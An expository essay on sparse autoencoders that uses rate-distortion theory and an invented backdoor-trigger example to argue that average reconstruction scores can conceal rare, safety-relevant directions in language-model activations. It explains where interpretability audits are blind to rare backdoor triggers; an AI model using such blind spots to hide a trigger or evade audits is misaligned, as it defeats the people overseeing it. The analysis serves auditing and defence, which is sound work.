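# What low reconstruction error hides about rare, safety-relevant structure in activations

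## Sparse autoencoders, their reconstruction scores and the argument to be tested

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct a language model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internals. SAEs are the most common kind of sparse dictionary, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). A close relative, the transcoder, predicts the output of one of the model's sublayers from that sublayer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

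Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, hoping that researchers would use it to audit AI agents and to develop defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse. An auditor who uses these dictionaries needs them to contain the directions that matter. But a dictionary is usually scored by how much of the model's internal state it fails to rebuild, averaged over a large body of text. The question is how much an auditor can learn from that average about directions that seldom occur or that are small when they do.

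### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it represents each token as a vector called the activation, which typically contains between several hundred and several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes its input from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its result back to it. Researchers train SAEs on the residual stream at a chosen layer or on the outputs of individual sublayers.

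The obvious way to read an activation is one number at a time, and it works badly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small one-layer transformer in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They proposed to read the activation as a sum of directions instead:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

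Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that direction present on this token. A feature is a direction that the model uses to represent something. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. An auditor can partly leave that open too, but saying that a dictionary "missed" something presupposes that there was something definite to find.

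An activation may represent far more features than it has numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so any additional direction must overlap with some of these. The paper's small networks could tolerate this overlap when their input features were sparse, meaning absent most of the time. The overlap caused interference, in which one feature registers faintly along the directions of others, and the networks needed a nonlinear step to filter it out.

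### What an SAE computes

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the resulting entries to zero. The decoder takes the entries that survive, multiplies each by its own dictionary direction and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

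$x$ has $n$ numbers and $f(x)$ has $M$, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The $M$ columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the learned directions latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model supposedly uses. A latent may match one feature, a blend of several, or none, and a feature may have no matching latent.

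Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss small on average over a large sample of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises codes that use many latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe these objectives as in tension because, for a given training method and dictionary size, a sparser code usually means a worse reconstruction. Neither term refers to a concept or to what the model later does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a latent's effects on the model's output can then serve as an independent check.

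The main variants differ in $\sigma$ and $S$.

- ReLU SAEs, the kind that Bricken and colleagues trained, set negative entries to zero and penalise the sum of the rest (the L1 norm).
- TopK SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models at OpenAI, keep the $k$ largest entries and zero all others, so they need no penalty.
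- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, zero every entry that falls below a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent, and penalise the number of nonzero entries directly.

Whatever the variant, something remains. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define the SAE error as the vector $x - \hat{x}$, the activation minus its reconstruction. ("Dark matter" is a common name for what a dictionary leaves unexplained, though authors do not all mean the same thing by it.)

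### Width, L0 and the fraction of variance unexplained

Width is the number of latents, $M$. The residual-stream SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have from about 16,000 latents to a million, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Width overstates the number of latents a dictionary uses, because some stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. By that standard, 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead. They also cite an earlier dictionary from Templeton and colleagues, in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

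L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Gemma Scope 2 sets L0 targets between 10 and 150 for its single-layer SAEs. So an SAE with a million latents may have to reconstruct each activation from a hundred or fewer of them.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average over tokens of $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. As a raw number it is hard to compare, since the typical size of an activation can differ by orders of magnitude from one layer to the next. Researchers therefore divide it by the total variance of the activations, which is the error of a dictionary that always outputs the mean activation $\bar{x}$. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

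$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. If the total variance is 100 and the mean squared error is 20, the FVU is 0.2 and the variance explained is 80%. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the Alignment Forum, gives a similar figure for an SAE with 32,768 latents on a small Qwen chat model. The SAE explained 80.81% of the variance, with an L0 of 63, on the kind of web text used to train it. Papers usually also report how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

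### Why these became the standard scores

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work, as test loss does in ordinary machine learning, but reported finding nothing satisfactory. They first tried an information measure, which assumes that the best dictionary minimises the total information in the autoencoder and the data together. This measure did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed, and dictionaries with hundreds of latents active per token could score better on it than much sparser ones. They instead relied on manual inspection, the share of tokens on which features fire, toy models with known answers, and reconstruction error. They included reconstruction error because a dictionary meant to explain what the layer does ought to reproduce the layer's activations.

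Reconstruction error is the part of that mixture that needs no judgement or labels, and training already computes it. It also separates dictionaries well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four SAEs of deliberately different designs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, and scored them on a range of benchmarks at 28 points during training. None of the benchmarks separated the four as clearly and consistently as MSE did. This makes MSE very attractive for choosing between two similar dictionaries, but it is not evidence that MSE measures the right thing. Chanin makes the general point that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would also pass tests of noise and discrimination.

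Researchers knew early on that the scores could mislead. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE that may use only one latent per token. It could have a latent for practically every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction at maximal sparsity but reveal no structure. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeat the example in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations. They regard a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as "necessary but not sufficient", but observe that this trade-off has dominated SAE development, usually as the headline result for a new design. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) still lists variance explained as one of the two main ways researchers evaluate SAEs.

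### Rare, faint, causally important, safety-relevant

Discussions of what dictionaries miss tend to run together four properties that a direction can have in almost any combination.

A direction is rare if it has a low firing frequency, meaning that it is present on a small share of the tokens in a specified body of text. The text has to be specified because the same direction can be rare in one body of text and common in another. The standard example is the refusal direction, which researchers find by averaging the residual stream at the last token of many harmful instructions and subtracting the same average for harmless ones. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* suggests that harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, books and papers, than in chat data, where users do make such requests. This suggestion is based on intuition rather than a count,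 but it is hard to doubt.

A direction is faint if its magnitude is small when it is present, however often that is. A direction could be present on every token at a hundredth of the activation's typical length, or on one token in a million at full strength. The averages discussed above combine faintness and rarity, which is one reason people confuse them.

A direction's causal importance depends on how the rest of the model uses it, which can be tested by intervening on the direction. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction is highly effective for steering a model towards or away from refusing, as *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) recounts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different kinds of refusal have geometrically different directions, but that steering along any of them has much the same effect.

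Bricken and colleagues argue that a feature affects the output more when it is more strongly active. This follows almost directly from the architecture of their one-layer model. For deeper models they give heuristic arguments, which they admit are not conclusive. Their argument compares stronger and weaker activations of the same feature. It does not justify ranking the importance of different features by their length, since a later layer can have large weights for a small direction and negligible weights for a large one.

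Whether a feature is safety-relevant depends on what people care about, not only on the model. The name of a small town, for example, is rare in most text, and its direction can matter a good deal to the model's answers, but nobody would ordinarily call it a safety matter. The same is true of the place name in one SAEBench test, which tries to edit the latents for "Paris" so that the model puts the city in Japan while still taking its language to be French. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script that is also harmless, though it is rare and has a clear causal role. Arabic-script text made up 0.13% of their training tokens, and setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

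A backdoor trigger is the case that worries people most. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when the input contains a particular string. The string is deliberately rare, because people would soon notice a trigger that turned up in ordinary text. The direction that registers the string is safety-relevant and causally important on the tokens where the string occurs. Whether that direction is faint depends on the model, and there is no reason to assume in advance that it is.

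### A running example

This invented example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A model's activations at some layer have a total variance of 100. Someone has planted a backdoor, and the model represents its trigger along one direction, orthogonal to everything else in the activations. When the trigger is present, the component along this direction has length 5 and squared magnitude 25. The trigger is present on one token in a million, and the component is exactly zero on all others.

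| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Total variance of the activations | 100 |
| Squared magnitude of the trigger component when present | 25 |
| Firing frequency | 1 in 1,000,000 tokens |
| Overlap with all other directions | none |

This trigger is rare but not faint. On the token where it occurs, it adds squared length equal to a quarter of the average token's squared distance from the mean. The least realistic assumption is that the trigger is orthogonal to the other features. Under superposition most features overlap with others, so a dictionary without a latent for the trigger might still capture part of it through the latents for overlapping features. In the invented case it can capture none, and the error from omitting the trigger adds to any other error.

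A trigger that occurs once per million tokens would appear many times in some of the samples that researchers use and probably not at all in others. The 400 million tokens used to train the SAE on the Qwen chat model would contain it about 400 times, provided that it occurred in the training text at that rate. A latent that tracked the trigger perfectly would fire about ten times in 10 million tokens and would count as alive. The samples used for scoring are often much smaller. McDougall and colleagues computed their metrics on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which would contain the trigger about twice. The scores in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* are averages over 20 texts of 2,048 tokens, and a sample of that size has about a 4% chance of containing the trigger at all.

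### The argument

The case against relying on reconstruction scores has four premises.

1. Average scores weight a direction by its frequency times its squared magnitude when present.
2. Some safety-relevant structure is rare or faint.
3. Dictionaries do leave such structure out.
4. People read a good score as evidence of coverage, meaning evidence that the dictionary contains the directions an auditor would want to find.

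If all four claims hold, people are reassured by a reconstruction score that would be nearly the same whether or not the dictionary contained the dangerous direction.

The first premise follows from algebra. Delisle and Tan call FVU "a variance-weighted average over directions", and the variance of a direction that is usually absent is very nearly its frequency times its squared magnitude. The second premise concerns language models and the third concerns dictionaries, so both need experiments.

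The third premise does not follow from the first. A score can give a direction almost no weight even when the dictionary has a good latent for it, and then the score is uninformative but harmless. Someone who accepts the first two premises can therefore still resist the conclusion by showing that SAEs in practice learn rare directions anyway, or that a direction without its own latent can be recovered from nearby latents.

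The fourth premise is about how readers interpret reconstruction scores, and it is the easiest to overstate. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a suite of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that variance explained was substantial at nearly every layer and took this as "evidence for their overall effectiveness". Effectiveness is a looser claim than coverage, and they also warn that variance explained does not measure how errors affect the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues are more cautious. They say the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and they list how much SAEs miss, and how much that matters in practice, as an open problem. The premise therefore describes a way of reading these scores that specialists have warned against in print. The argument requires only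 that people who choose dictionaries for safety work still read them that way.

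## What rate-distortion theory says about dropping rare directions

An SAE is a lossy compressor because it replaces each activation with a short code and accepts some error on decoding. Rate-distortion theory describes exactly what the best lossy compressor keeps with a given number of bits. It gives a reason why dictionaries would leave out rare directions, though not the one its best-known example suggests.

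### Shannon's function and its SAE counterpart

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion function, $R(D)$, is the smallest number of bits per symbol with which any encoder and decoder can reproduce a source at an average distortion of at most $D$. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, give the formula:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}\,d(x,\hat{x})\,\le\, D} I(x;\hat{x})$$

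Here $d$ is the distortion between a value and its reconstruction, usually their squared difference. The mutual information $I(x;\hat{x})$ is the number of bits the reconstruction carries about the original. The minimum is over every rule for choosing reconstructions that keeps the average distortion at or below $D$. In general, an encoder can approach this minimum only by encoding long blocks of symbols together.

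*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) applies this to SAEs using a hypothetical sender and receiver who both have the trained SAE. The sender transmits only the code $f(x)$, and the receiver decodes it. The rate is the average number of active latents (L0), and the distortion is the mean squared error. The dictionary doesn't count toward the rate because both parties already have it.

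There is some justification for using L0 as a stand-in for the rate, although it is not a number of bits. György, Linder and Zeger (1999), in *On the Rate-Distortion Function of Random Vectors and Stationary Sources*, studied vectors in which a varying subset of the coordinates is continuous and the rest are discrete. An SAE's code is such a vector, since most of its entries are exactly zero. They showed that the expected number of continuous coordinates equals the source's rate-distortion dimension, which measures how fast the required rate grows as the permitted distortion shrinks to zero. At very small distortions, then, each active latent accounts for about the same number of bits. An SAE that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained is far from that limit, and the bits needed to indicate which latents are active can no longer be ignored. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira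 and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the L1 norm of the code as the rate.

### Reverse water-filling

The best-known example of a code that drops small directions involves Gaussian sources. Encoding one Gaussian variable of variance $\sigma^2$ with mean squared error $D$ takes $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/D)$ bits when $D$ is below $\sigma^2$ and zero bits otherwise, so each additional bit cuts the error to a quarter of its previous value.

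Now suppose there are several independent Gaussian components and a limit on their total error. A small increase in a component's rate reduces its error in proportion to the error it still has, so if two coded components had different errors, moving bits to the one with the larger error would lower the total. The best code therefore gives every coded component the same error, which Cover and Thomas picture as a water level. Under this procedure, called reverse water-filling, components with variances above the level get enough bits to bring their errors down to it. Those with variances below it get no bits, and the decoder outputs their mean.

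With variances of 10, 1 and 0.01 and a water level of 0.5, the result is:

| Variance of the component | Rate | Error left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.16 bits | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 bits | 0.01 |

The code uses 2.66 bits and leaves an error of 1.01 out of a total variance of 11.01, an FVU of 9.2%. The reconstruction omits the third direction entirely, but this barely affects the score because that direction held only 0.09% of the variance. The code would allocate bits to it only if the water level fell below 0.01. At that level, the other two components would use a total of 8.3 bits, and the FVU would be 0.27%.

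The rare trigger in the running example has squared magnitude 25 on one token in a million, so its variance is about 0.000025, which is 1/20,000 of the water level in the table. However, the result above may not apply directly to such a rare trigger.

### Rare directions are spikes

The calculation does not apply to rare features, because it assumes that every component is Gaussian and so present on every token in a varying amount. A rare feature is zero on almost every token and large on a few. For a given variance and squared-error distortion, a Gaussian source takes the most bits to describe, and a source of rare spikes takes far fewer.

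Chang (2009), in *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences*, analysed a source that is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a Gaussian value. If the Gaussian has variance 1 and $R_G$ is its rate-distortion function, the rate of the spiky source lies between two bounds:

$$p\,R_G(D/p) \;\le\; R(D) \;\le\; H(p) + p\,R_G(D/p)$$

The upper bound corresponds to a simple scheme that sends the positions of the spikes exactly, using $H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits per symbol, and then sends their values approximately. The lower bound assumes that the decoder already has the positions. Chang raised the lower bound by roughly $p\log_2(1/p)$ at small distortions, which closes almost the whole gap when spikes are rare. Sending the positions is therefore close to optimal.

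For the trigger, $H(p)$ is about 0.000021 bits per token, or 21 bits per occurrence. The trigger's length is always 5, so the decoder needs no other information. If the length varied like a Gaussian with the same mean square, another 3.3 bits per occurrence would reduce the error to 1% of the original. A Gaussian component with the trigger's variance would need 3.3 bits on every token to reach the same error, more than 100,000 times as many.

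Suppose the source contains the trigger as well as the three Gaussian components. At a water level of 0.5, extra rate used on the larger components removes squared error at about 0.69 per bit. Recording one occurrence of the trigger removes 25 for 21 bits, or about 1.2 per bit. The best code therefore records the trigger and still drops the third Gaussian component, although that component has 400 times the trigger's variance. The number of bits needed per occurrence grows only logarithmically as the trigger becomes rarer. A trigger that occurred once in a billion tokens would need 31 bits per occurrence and would still be worth recording.

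Weidmann and Vetterli (2012), in *Rate Distortion Behavior of Sparse Sources*, distinguish reverse water-filling, where the statistics of the source determine in advance which components the code will use, from sparse coding, where the encoder chooses components afresh for each sample. An SAE's encoder also chooses afresh for each token, so the theory of sparse sources is more relevant to it. They also found that the rate-distortion function of a very sparse binary source is almost a straight line. A near-optimal encoder with too few bits can list the positions of the ones in order until the bits run out. Such a code gets some occurrences exactly right and misses the others completely.

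The spike model is also an idealisation. Weidmann and Vetterli warn that it fails for image coefficients at higher rates, because real coefficients do not jump between exactly zero and large values. Activations presumably depart from the model in a similar way, since under superposition a feature's direction picks up faint interference on tokens where the feature is absent. This makes the trigger somewhat harder to code than the figures above imply, but seems unlikely to offset a factor of 100,000.

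### A price on active latents and a limit on their number

SAE training minimises squared error plus a sparsity penalty, not bits. Take a feature that is orthogonal to everything else, is present on a share $p$ of tokens with squared magnitude $a^2$, and would be reproduced exactly by a single latent. Suppose that the penalty is $\lambda$ per active latent. Without the latent, each occurrence of the feature adds $a^2$ to the loss. With it, each occurrence adds $\lambda$. Giving the feature a latent therefore lowers the average loss by

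$$p\,(a^2 - \lambda)$$

This is positive whenever $a^2$ exceeds $\lambda$, whatever the value of $p$, because a rare feature incurs the penalty only when it also brings the benefit. With $\lambda = 1$, the trigger's latent would lower the loss by 24 each time it fired and leave it unchanged the rest of the time.

Other sparsity rules lead to the same result. With an L1 penalty, the feature is worth coding when its magnitude $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and this threshold again doesn't depend on the feature's frequency. In a TopK SAE, the squared magnitude of the weakest latent in the top $k$ replaces $\lambda$. If 50 roughly orthogonal latents explain 80 of a total variance of 100, they average about 1.6 each, and a trigger with squared magnitude 25 would easily displace the weakest of them.

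So the sparsity penalty is a filter against faint features, not rare ones. With unlimited width, the best dictionary would have a latent for every feature whose squared magnitude exceeds $\lambda$. Real dictionaries have a fixed number of latents, $M$. Since each feature contributes separately to the loss, the best choice is then the $M$ features with the largest $p(a^2-\lambda)$, and frequency counts in full. With $\lambda=1$ again, the trigger scores 0.000024. A feature with squared magnitude 1.24, barely above the price, gets the same score if it is present on one token in 10,000. **It is the limit on dictionary size, and not sparsity, that disfavours rarity.**

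How severe this is depends on how many features are competing. If the average token contains 100 features, the frequencies of all features add up to 100. Up to 100 million features could then be at least as frequent as the trigger, enough to fill a dictionary of a million latents 100 times. The actual number could be anywhere below that limit.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive the special case in which all features have squared magnitude 1. A latent for a feature with frequency $p$ then reduces the loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, so a growing dictionary adds features in decreasing order of frequency. If the frequencies follow a power law, the loss falls as a power of the dictionary's width, as it does in practice.

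They add that rare features are even less likely to get a latent if some features are manifolds, curved sets of points such as a circle, rather than single directions. An SAE can reduce its error on a circle by covering it with more and more latents, each of which fires on a shorter arc. If the circle is common, a slightly finer covering can lower the loss more than a first latent for a rare feature would. In one of their simulations, where the most frequent feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, a dictionary with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

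Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this. Extra latents stopped helping early on toy manifolds whose points also varied in their distance from the origin, which may be more realistic. The possibility is still a reason to be cautious about widening the dictionary as a remedy, since most of the added latents could go to features it already covers.

### Single-concept latents and the cost of leaving one out

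The argument so far gave each feature a latent of its own. Mencattini and colleagues ask what happens if latents may combine concepts, their term for the features that generate the data. Their model makes four assumptions:

1. The concepts are orthogonal directions of length one, each either fully present or absent.
2. The SAE has no bias terms.
3. An SAE whose latents each stand for one concept uses the same directions to encode and to decode.
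4. Every latent is a plain sum of concepts, with weights of zero or one.

They prove that the third loses no generality in this setting. They describe the others as simplifications and not as claims about real activations.

Let $\|c\|_0$ be the number of concepts present on a token. For a dictionary in which every latent stands for one concept, and which never reports a concept that is absent, they prove that

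$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\,\|c\|_0$$

The proof counts the concepts present on each token. Each concept adds one to the rate if it has an active latent and one to the squared error if it does not, so the rate and squared error sum to the number of concepts present. The dictionary can only change how that total is split between the two. A concept that the dictionary omits adds exactly its probability of being present to the distortion.

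For example, suppose a dictionary has two latents for three concepts with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.000001. The sum $D+R$ is 0.700001. The best dictionary represents the two common concepts and has a rate of 0.7 and a distortion of 0.000001. In general, the lowest distortion that $M$ single-concept latents can reach is the combined probability of the concepts they omit, so the best dictionary omits the rarest. Because the possible distortions depend on which concepts the dictionary omits, the curve of rate against distortion is a staircase. The last step is very easy to miss when the omitted concept has a probability of one in a million.

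A latent that mixes concepts can do better than this on both rate and distortion, but is harder to interpret. Mencattini and colleagues therefore add polysemanticity as a third quantity. They measure it as one minus the squared cosine of the angle between a latent's direction and the closest concept direction, averaged over latents. It is zero if each latent matches a single concept and grows as latents become mixtures. They prove that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the attainable rate or distortion. This result doesn't depend on any of the four assumptions, because a stricter limit only leaves fewer SAEs to choose from.

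Could a rare concept be covered by such a mixture? Their three-concept example has a dictionary with two latents, both of which may be active at once. Suppose that the alternative to separate latents for concepts $j$ and $k$ is to replace the latent for $j$ with one that fires only when $i$ and $j$ occur together. The replacement lowers the error if and only if

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

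where each $p$ is the probability that exactly the listed concepts are present. The left side is the probability that $j$ occurs with $i$, and the right side the probability that it occurs without it. If $i$ is the trigger, the condition holds only for a companion that appears more often with the trigger than without it, and so is itself about as rare. The latent of a common concept has nothing to gain from including the trigger.

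Where a mixture does win, the dictionary reconstructs the rare concept and its score improves, but no latent corresponds to that concept alone. An auditor cannot use distortion to tell this dictionary from one with a clean latent for each concept.

### Scoring by description length

A wide dictionary can easily reach a low L0, since L0 leaves out the bits needed to identify each active latent among millions. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting bits instead. An analyst sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the loss, trains a range of SAEs that meet it, and selects the one with the shortest description. They call the result an MDL-SAE, after the minimum description length principle. Strictly, the description includes the decoder, but the sender transmits it only once, so its share becomes negligible on a large dataset.

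Describing one token takes at most about $L_0(B + \log_2 M)$ bits, where $B$ is the number of bits used for each active latent's value, $M is the number of latents in the dictionary, and $\log_2 M$ is the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7-bit values, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens is the opposite extreme, with an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues put its description at 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. Both figures are higher than the SAE's 1,405 bits, so the SAE still has the shorter description.

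In a comparison of SAEs on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error but different widths, the SAE with the shortest description had a dictionary of pen strokes. Wider dictionaries tended towards whole digits and narrower ones towards small fragments. Description length is a better criterion than L0 for choosing among dictionaries of common features. Whether it helps with rare features depends on how one calculates it.

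Under the upper bound, an extra latent lengthens the code that identifies every other latent. In the GPT-2 example this adds about 3,750 bits per million tokens, far too many for a latent that fires only once in that span. Ayonrinde and colleagues also give a more exact measure, which counts the entropy of each latent's activity. By that measure, the trigger's latent adds only the 21 bits calculated earlier. But the tolerance still applies to the average loss, and omitting the trigger raises the average squared error by only 0.000025. If two dictionaries meet the tolerance and differ only in whether they have the trigger's latent, minimizing description length selects the one without it.

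Another approach is to count the remaining error in bits. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) does this for visual dictionaries made of blocks of latents. Its description length includes the bits needed to code the leftover error down to a distortion floor $\delta$. In the strict water-filling version, leftover directions with variances below $\delta$ add no bits, so omitting the trigger again adds nothing to the description length. But for its calculations, the paper uses the smooth formula $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\sigma^2/\delta)$ to avoid a jump when a variance crosses the floor. With $\delta=0.5$, omitting the trigger adds about 36 bits per million tokens under this formula, which is more than the 21 bits needed to code it.

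The margin of 15 bits would also have to cover storing the trigger's direction. If that takes 8,000 bits (1,000 numbers at 8 bits each), including the latent shortens the total description after roughly 540 million tokens. A description-length score can therefore favour including a rare feature, given enough data and a suitable penalty for the remaining error, but the version with a fixed error tolerance does not.

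Choosing an SAE by description length may help indirectly, by freeing latents in a dictionary of fixed width. SAEs often split one feature into several latents for different contexts, and choosing by description length would avoid some of these splits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a toy case with two features, where adding a third latent for their joint occurrence always lowers L0 but shortens the description only if the features are strongly enough correlated. The freed latents would go to the features with the next-highest $p(a^2-\lambda)$, and the trigger could still be far down that list.

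### What a score guarantees

Anyone with an SAE's FVU can work out what it rules out, without assuming that the SAE is optimal. Let $V$ be the total variance of the activations. The mean squared error is then $\text{FVU}\times V$, and the error along any one direction cannot exceed this total. If the reconstruction contains nothing along an orthogonal direction, the error there is $p\,a^2$. So the direction can be wholly absent whenever

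$$p\,a^2 \le \text{FVU}\times V$$

If $p\,a^2$ is larger than $\text{FVU}\times V$, the reconstruction must contain at least part of the direction. At most a fraction $\text{FVU}\times V/(p\,a^2)$ of its squared magnitude can be missing.

In the running example, $V$ is 100. The table shows how common a direction with the trigger's squared magnitude of 25 could be and still be missing entirely.

| FVU | Highest frequency at which the direction could be absent |
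|---|---|
| 20% | 80% of tokens |
| 10% | 40% of tokens |
| 1% | 4% of tokens |
| 0.1% | 0.4% of tokens |
| 0.000025% | 1 token in a million |

The last row gives the score that would guarantee some trace of the trigger. Omitting the trigger adds $2.5\times10^{-7}$ to the FVU, which would raise an FVU of 0.2 to 0.20000025. When papers report variance explained to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, the rounding step is 400 times as large as this difference.

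If anything, the bound overstates how sensitive the score is to a dropped direction, because the decoder's bias can supply the direction's average amount without any latent. The average squared error left by an on-off direction with squared magnitude 25 is then $25\,p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 6.25. At an FVU of 10%, such a direction could lack a latent no matter how often it was active. The same 10% would also accommodate the loss of 400,000 triggers, each as strong and as rare as the one in the example. They could not all be orthogonal in a space of a few thousand dimensions, but they would so rarely occur on the same token that the total error would still be about the sum of their individual errors.

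These are statements about what is possible. It would be very strange for an SAE at 10% FVU to lack a strong direction present on 40% of tokens, because a latent for that direction would lower the loss more than almost any other. Training therefore gives some assurance, which FVU alone does not, that the SAE captures common directions. It gives almost no such assurance for a direction present on one token in a million, because latents for a great many other features may lower the loss more.

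### Averages, worst cases and weights

Average squared error is only one way to measure distortion. Cover and Thomas note that one could reasonably judge a sequence by its largest distortion instead of its average, but that their theory does not directly cover this case. They also report complaints about squared error in speech coding, where a slight time shift that a listener would barely notice produces a large error. An auditor has the opposite problem, because what the model does can change a lot even when the average error is very small.

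Rate-distortion theory usually limits the expected distortion, so a rare failure still counts if it is large enough. The theory's other standard definition, which Chang calls the strong sense, is more tolerant of rare failures. It requires only that the probability of exceeding the limit go to zero as blocks grow longer. Chang points out that a code can meet this requirement and still have an expected distortion at least twice the limit, because it does very badly on a set of blocks whose probability goes to zero.

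Even the maximum error over tokens might not reveal that the trigger has been omitted. If the average squared error is 20, omitting the trigger raises the error on its token to about 45. An average of 20 is compatible with errors of 45 or more on as many as 44% of tokens, so the affected token might not stand out. A more useful worst-case score would compute, for each direction, the share of its squared magnitude that is missing when the direction is present, and take the largest. For the omitted trigger that share is 100%, however rare the trigger is. Computing this score requires a list of the directions, or at least a set of examples in which each one occurs.

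Importance weights have the same problem. The toy models of superposition that Bereska and colleagues build on minimise a weighted error, $\sum_i \omega_i (f_i - f_i')^2$, where $\omega_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $f_i'$ is its reconstructed value. In the running example, a weight of 40,000 would make omitting the trigger count as much as losing 1% of the total variance. Researchers can assign such weights in a toy model because they chose its features. An auditor who knew the trigger's direction well enough to weight it would have little need for a dictionary to find it. Weighting tokens is more practical than weighting directions, since one can collect harmful requests without knowing how the model represents them. Some training methods instead give more weight to badly reconstructed tokens. Any weighting that relies on examples of a backdoor would miss one whose trigger is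 unknown.

### Trained SAEs are not optimal codes

Much of this theory describes the best possible codes, so it may not fully apply to real SAEs, which are trained by gradient descent on a finite sample. Real SAEs also encode one token at a time with a very simple encoder, and their features overlap. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not exactly describe SAEs trained on neural activations, and Michaud and colleagues accept that overlapping features violate their assumptions.

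The gap affects one of the paper's own tests. Mencattini and colleagues checked whether common interpretability metrics change as their theorem predicts when SAEs have tighter limits on rate and distortion. The metric that relies on a language model to explain latents changed in the opposite direction in 89% of comparisons between TopK SAEs on Gemma, where chance would give 50%. They conclude that it may be an unreliable measure of polysemanticity. But the theorem concerns the best value attainable within each limit, while the test compares pairs of individual SAEs, so a badly trained SAE could produce the wrong order even if the metric were perfect.

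Dead latents are direct evidence that trained dictionaries fall short of the optimum. The large dictionaries described in section 1 had them, and in one they were the majority. If a shortage of latents were all that kept rare features out, no latent would sit idle while features remained to be learned. Training probably also makes rare features harder to learn, because a rare trigger occurs only a few times and a ReLU latent gets no gradient from the occurrences on which it does not fire. Real SAEs therefore likely do worse on rare features than optimal codes of the same width, though the theory does not prove this. Overlap between features could have the opposite effect, by letting latents for common features reconstruct part of a rare one.

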